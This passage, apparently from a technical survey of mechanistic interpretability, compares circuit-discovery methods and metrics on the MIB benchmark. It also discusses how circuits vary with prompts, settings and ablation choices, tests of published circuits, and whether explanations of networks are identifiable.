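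Nikankin and colleagues studied how to choose edges after scoring them. They found that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they recomputed the scores on many resampled sets of prompts and dropped the edges whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores and chose the remaining edges by absolute score. Their circuits had some of the lowest CMD values in the competition, at 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, their CMD was 0.45, about three times that of EAP-IG-inputs.

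Small leads over the baselines may not be meaningful, because the entries were run on the hidden test set, while the baseline figures listed beside them match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' CPR of 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small is above the listed baseline of 1.85, but EAP-IG-inputs also scored 1.89 on the hidden set.

The new methods for finding variables used low-dimensional and non-linear transformations of the activations and improved considerably on the baselines. Sutter and colleagues' results on non-linear alignments are a reason for some caution, since a flexible enough transformation can match an algorithm that the network doesn't use. The hidden names and objects in the IOI test set guard against some of these false matches.

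### A leaderboard score of 5.6

Arora and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning a single ordering of components for all circuit sizes, ranked first on the MIB leaderboard. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led on every combination of model and task by 46% to 343%.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits shifted the logit difference far more than the full models do. Arora and colleagues trained the method to maximise the logit difference, and CPR has no upper limit, which helps explain the high score.

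CPR has two weaknesses, both acknowledged in the paper that introduced it. First, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. Second, CPR depends mostly on large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only a tenth comes from circuits with 10% or less, although researchers usually want small circuits. Even a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25, only because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes everything.

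Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, the share of prompts for which the original answer still has a higher logit than the altered prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Overshooting doesn't raise this score, because the size of the lead doesn't count. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. This advantage is much smaller than on the leaderboard, but it shows that the method finds good small circuits as well as strong ones.

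In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who developed JuntaLearner, compared the component-level circuits that Arora and colleagues had released with circuits from a single untuned run of JuntaLearner on the public test set. To examine the overshoot, they split each method's CPR into the area below 1 and the area above it. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead was in the area above 1.

CMD reverses the ranking. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge scores had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 in the original MIB results, so by this measure Matryoshka Attribution's circuits probably resemble the full models less than random ones would. This is a fair criticism of using these circuits to describe the whole model, but a weaker criticism of the method, because one could train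 the scores to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it.

### Measuring removal and specificity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also argue that faithfulness leaves out something important. It shows how much of the behaviour a circuit can support, but the model might manage just as well without that circuit. They therefore measure the effect of overwriting the circuit itself:

removal = (M_full − M_removed) / (M_full − M_empty)

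M_removed is the logit difference when only the circuit takes its values from the altered prompt. The measure is called "kill", and a score of 1 means that overwriting the circuit does as much damage as overwriting every candidate component.

A circuit could also score well on removal because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. To detect this, they overwrite the same components while the model does other tasks:

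specificity = min(1, removal on the task) − average of max(0, removal on each other task)

This one is called "net". Suppose that overwriting an IOI circuit gives a removal score of 0.9 on IOI and scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The last score counts as 0, because helping one task shouldn't make up for damaging another. The average over the four other tasks is then 0.1, so the specificity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

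The circuit recognition score combines results across circuit sizes by capping each value at 1 and averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that small circuits count for more. The choice of score can change which method ranks first. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ordering of the heads recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, then overshot. The second ordering had a higher CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and a very slightly better CMD, but the first had a higher circuit recognition score (0.76 to 0.59). Because of the cap, a circuit that overshoots the model scores the same as one that matches it.

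The main experiments covered attention heads in three models and five tasks. Here are the average circuit recognition scores:

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
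| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did better on removal in 12 of the 15 combinations and on specificity in 13, while Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in 8. Each method does best on the measure closest to its training, which is removal for JuntaLearner and faithfulness for Matryoshka Attribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the same explanation. Neither removal nor faithfulness is therefore a neutral way to decide between the two methods.

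Without tuning, JuntaLearner has only a tiny lead over exact patching. The tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried between 24 and 76 configurations for each combination and reported the best one for each measure. The method's speed on large models is a stronger argument for using it than its lead over exact patching.

The table ranks heads by signed score for exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG. Ranking them by absolute score instead lowered all three methods' averages. For exact patching, the average for removal fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and the average for faithfulness from 0.59 to 0.50. This makes sense because a head that works against the right answer can have a large absolute score, and overwriting it improves performance.

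In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative on three. It selected many of the same heads regardless of the task, so overwriting them reduced performance on other tasks more than on the intended one. The other two measures do not detect this problem.

### Scores that don't use interventions

Some methods credit components without overwriting anything. They are fast and often need no altered prompts, so it would be convenient if their results matched those from patching.

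Information flow routes, one of the methods in MIB, scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. The score is the size of the input (the sum of its absolute values) minus the size of what remains after subtracting the sender's output, with negative results set to zero. Suppose a component's input is (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from one sender and (1, 0) from another. The input has a size of 4. Subtracting the first sender's output leaves (1, 0), so that sender scores 4 − 1 = 3. Subtracting the second's leaves (2, 1), so that sender scores 4 − 3 = 1. The first sender gets three quarters of the credit, even if its output has no effect on what the receiver computes.

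The results depended heavily on the task. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.22 for this method, far better than the 0.75 for random scores but much worse than EAP's 0.01. On IOI in the same model, it scored 0.83, worse than random. Across all the models and tasks, treating addition and subtraction as one task, it beat random scores in 8 of 11 cases.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found even less agreement in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. A reward model turns its final residual stream into a single number, so each layer's direct contribution to the reward is easy to calculate. Nadaf ranked the attention and MLP layers of two such models by the size of this contribution, and again by the effect of patching them with activations from a worse response. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model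 and −0.027 in the other.

In one comparison of how helpful two responses were, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution (5.60), but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf attributes this to the network's ability to compensate for a late layer but not for an early one. A simpler reason to expect a mismatch is that the calculation measures only a layer's direct effect, while patching measures its total effect. Swapping the first MLP layer between two different responses also replaces much of the information about which words they contain. The experiment used just one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations are not very reliable, but more data would probably show the same kind of mismatch.

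*Beyond Patching* has a more encouraging result for its method, which uses gradients for the model's weights rather than its activations and needs several paraphrases of each prompt instead of an altered version. The idea is that paraphrases differ in wording but call for the same computation, so the directions their gradients share should reflect the task. The method finds these directions in each layer and gives more credit to heads that contribute more to them.

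The researchers tested the rankings by patching more and more of the highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small. On six tasks, the behaviour disappeared about as fast as with rankings from EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it disappeared faster over the first ten heads. Ranking heads only by the size of their gradients did little better than ranking them at random. Scores that don't use interventions can therefore agree with patching results, but patching is needed to identify which ones do.

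### Cost, access and interactions

The table compares the main methods. "Activations" means the method has to read and overwrite the model's activations. Each run is for one pair of prompts unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One run per component or edge | Activations | Tests each part separately |
| ACDC | One run per edge tested | Activations | Tests each edge with the rejected ones still overwritten, so order matters |
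| Attribution patching and EAP | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Activations and gradients | Ignores them |
| EAP-IG-inputs | About five times as much as EAP | Activations and gradients | Mixes them into the score of each edge |
| Shapley values | Thousands of runs over many inputs | Activations | Averages over many sets of overwritten components |
| Regression on random ablations (COAR) | Tens of thousands of runs or more for a set of inputs | Activations or weights | Averages over random sets, then fits a model without interactions |
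| Edge pruning and uniform gradient sampling | A training run, with high memory use | Activations and gradients | Overwrites many edges together |
| Matryoshka Attribution | One training run for all circuit sizes | Activations and gradients | Overwrites everything outside the circuit together |
| JuntaLearner | One training run, with a cost that doesn't grow with the number of heads | Activations and gradients | Overwrites sets of heads together |
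| Distributed alignment search | One training run per variable and place | Activations and gradients | Swaps several directions together, usually in one place |
| Information flow routes | One run per prompt | Activations, reading only | Ignores them |

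## How far the results depend on prompts, settings and assumptions

Benchmarks fix the prompts, the replacement values and the output measure so that only the method varies. In ordinary research, each team chooses these itself. A circuit is easier to trust if it stays much the same with another sample of prompts or another reasonable setting, but often it does not.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of patching a single edge varies across prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the effect using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, and the gradient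 approximation adds more.

They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than tasks. To imitate the effect of a limited sample, they made 100 datasets by drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement, and found a circuit for each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

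| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, redrawing the same examples changed the circuits most. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in the prompts than individual edges are under sampling noise. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

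The circuits found also depended on the method's settings. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19. Changing the replacement value and taking the median score across prompts instead of the sum gave a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size explains only part of this, since the overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

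The results for the other two tasks in this model are harder to interpret. The circuits had 3 to 25 edges and errors of 0.69 to 0.82, so they disagreed with the full model on most prompts. Larger circuits that reproduced the behaviour might have been more stable.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above their own average of 0.56.

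A better scoring formula can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step between the two inputs the same weight, but an activation may barely change in one step and change a lot in the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

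Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is a = x², and the output is a², so the output changes by 1. With many steps, CEAP gives a score of 1, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 because it puts too much weight on the early steps, where the gradient is small and the activation hardly moves. In tests on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG circuits did and were similarly faithful.

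### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap between circuits could mean that a method is unreliable, or that the model contains several sets of edges that work equally well. To tell these apart, we can test whether a circuit found on one kind of input also works on another.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", where each letter stands for a word, then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, which doesn't change the copying rule. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, each with three sets of words, and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

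In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different word-frequency bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of specialisation by frequency. In all five models, word frequency accounted for a difference in overlap of at most 0.032.

The circuits also worked on one another's inputs. In the largest model, they were correct on 88% of sequences in their own condition and 86% in the others. For each of the four larger models, the researchers compared the full circuits with a core of the edges common to all five conditions. Adding every edge found in at least three conditions to this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between it and the full circuits.

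In the largest model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words, a difference that the averages obscure. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the circuits are not all interchangeable.

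They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between sequences from different bands, and the answer nearly always transferred with it in the four larger models. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because in three of the five models they report the result for the last layer, where such a swap transfers the answer regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

A control experiment provides better support for their tests. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the extra edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms,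 at least when the difference is this large.

These results are compatible with those of Méloux and colleagues. A single list of edges can be an unreliable guide to which edges matter, even if the circuit it describes works well. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

The circuit that researchers find may depend on the sentence template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that circuits for individual subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, an intervention using another sentence's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. Templates also affected the circuits for the other tasks. The paper concludes that researchers may never find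 a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing each circuit, and subject-verb agreement was the one task they didn't paraphrase. The copying experiment shows that low overlap alone doesn't establish separate mechanisms. However, a new template changes more about a sentence than a rarer word does, so the results for word frequency may not apply to templates. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would help show whether the mechanisms are separate.

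### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The score of a given circuit depends on how researchers test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the published IOI circuit fixed and varied how they evaluated it. The original score of 87% came from mean-ablating heads separately at each token position.

Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. When the edges were also separated by token position, the median score was well above 100%, although this version of the test matches the proposed circuit most closely. When ablating heads, resampled values gave lower scores than averages. Ablating at every position, instead of leaving the positions named in the circuit intact, also lowered the scores.

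The order of the arithmetic matters too. Here are invented logit differences for two prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Averaging the logit differences first gives the circuit a score of 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

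Some individual prompts had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* explains such outliers by noting that faithfulness, like a patching score, becomes erratic when the full model's output barely differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. On the tasks the paper examines, the sentences with the worst faithfulness tended to have small differences of this kind, and they also tended to have a smaller raw gap between circuit and model than other sentences. This probably explains the outliers better than the spread among ordinary prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

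Faithfulness averaged over a whole dataset can also be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in Gemma.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that some evaluations also inflate scores by keeping every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the common core from about 0.12 to about 0.97, mostly because of edges that the search had not selected.

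It isn't always possible to say which test is right. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information, so the edge has to be included. Three search methods that used resampling appeared to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but their edge-scoring versions recovered the resampling circuit perfectly.

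The choice of ablation partly defines the task. For indirect object identification (IOI), Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% doesn't tell us whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

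- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been overwritten, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The tests covered two circuits in compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

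| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. If a circuit's logit difference were 3.55 on every prompt and the model's were 3.56, the circuit would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real faults.

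The published circuits did better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they clearly capture something about the behaviour. But they also include parts that the behaviour doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

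### Locating a fact and editing it

We can also test a claim about location by checking whether it helps someone change the model. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to support editing facts in the middle MLP layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, we might instead expect edits to work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

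This is a serious problem for using tracing to choose which layer to edit. It is a weaker objection to using tracing to locate information, because an edit can succeed at a layer that plays no part in normal recall. Suppose layer 6 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" when the prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and layer 12 adds nothing to the logit of any city. If we edited layer 12 to add 6 to the logit of "Rome" on this prompt, the model would answer "Rome", even though layer 12 never stored the fact and layer 6 still adds 4 to the logit of "Paris".

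A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact. The mismatch doesn't show that tracing is reliable either. Zhang and Nanda found that tracing results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the output. Tracing identifies where restoring an activation brings back an answer, which may be neither where the weights store the fact nor where the fact is easiest to overwrite.

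### Several explanations for one network

More data and better estimates would reduce sampling noise but might still leave more than one explanation possible. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

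Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then accept either. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

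The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways, consistent with the activations, to interpret its neurons as logic gates. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms had alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

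Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. No network had just one explanation in the search that started with circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

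XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so many explanations can easily fit it. Méloux and colleagues therefore also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to logic gates, though the network is still tiny compared with a language model.

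One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, but point out that researchers who adopt it should say what they want the explanation to do.

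Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments, and it is hard to justify rejecting a very different circuit because it has one more component. Méloux and colleagues suggest either requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, with a causal reason for leaving components out, or combining several kinds of evidence.

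The copying experiment in the Pythia models fits this second suggestion. Circuits worked on one another's inputs, but this alone doesn't show that they use one mechanism, because XOR circuits with identical answers can have different interpretations. The core shared by all conditions also supports a single mechanism, because it contained a disproportionate number of previous token and induction heads, which other researchers had already linked to copying.

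Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their experiments to their causal claims. They examined 10 papers on mechanistic interpretability and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions. Many presented scores such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why a high score would rule out other explanations. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, had similar results, though some exact counts depended on the coding rules.

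Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For the claim that S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", the strategy would be path patching with three unrelated names. Two assumptions are that the new names remove the repetition without disturbing how the heads normally work, and that the effects of the two groups of heads do not interact in ways that patching one site at a time would miss. A researcher could test the first by repeating the experiment with a different corrupted sentence. If the effect disappeared, the claim would hold only for the original comparison.
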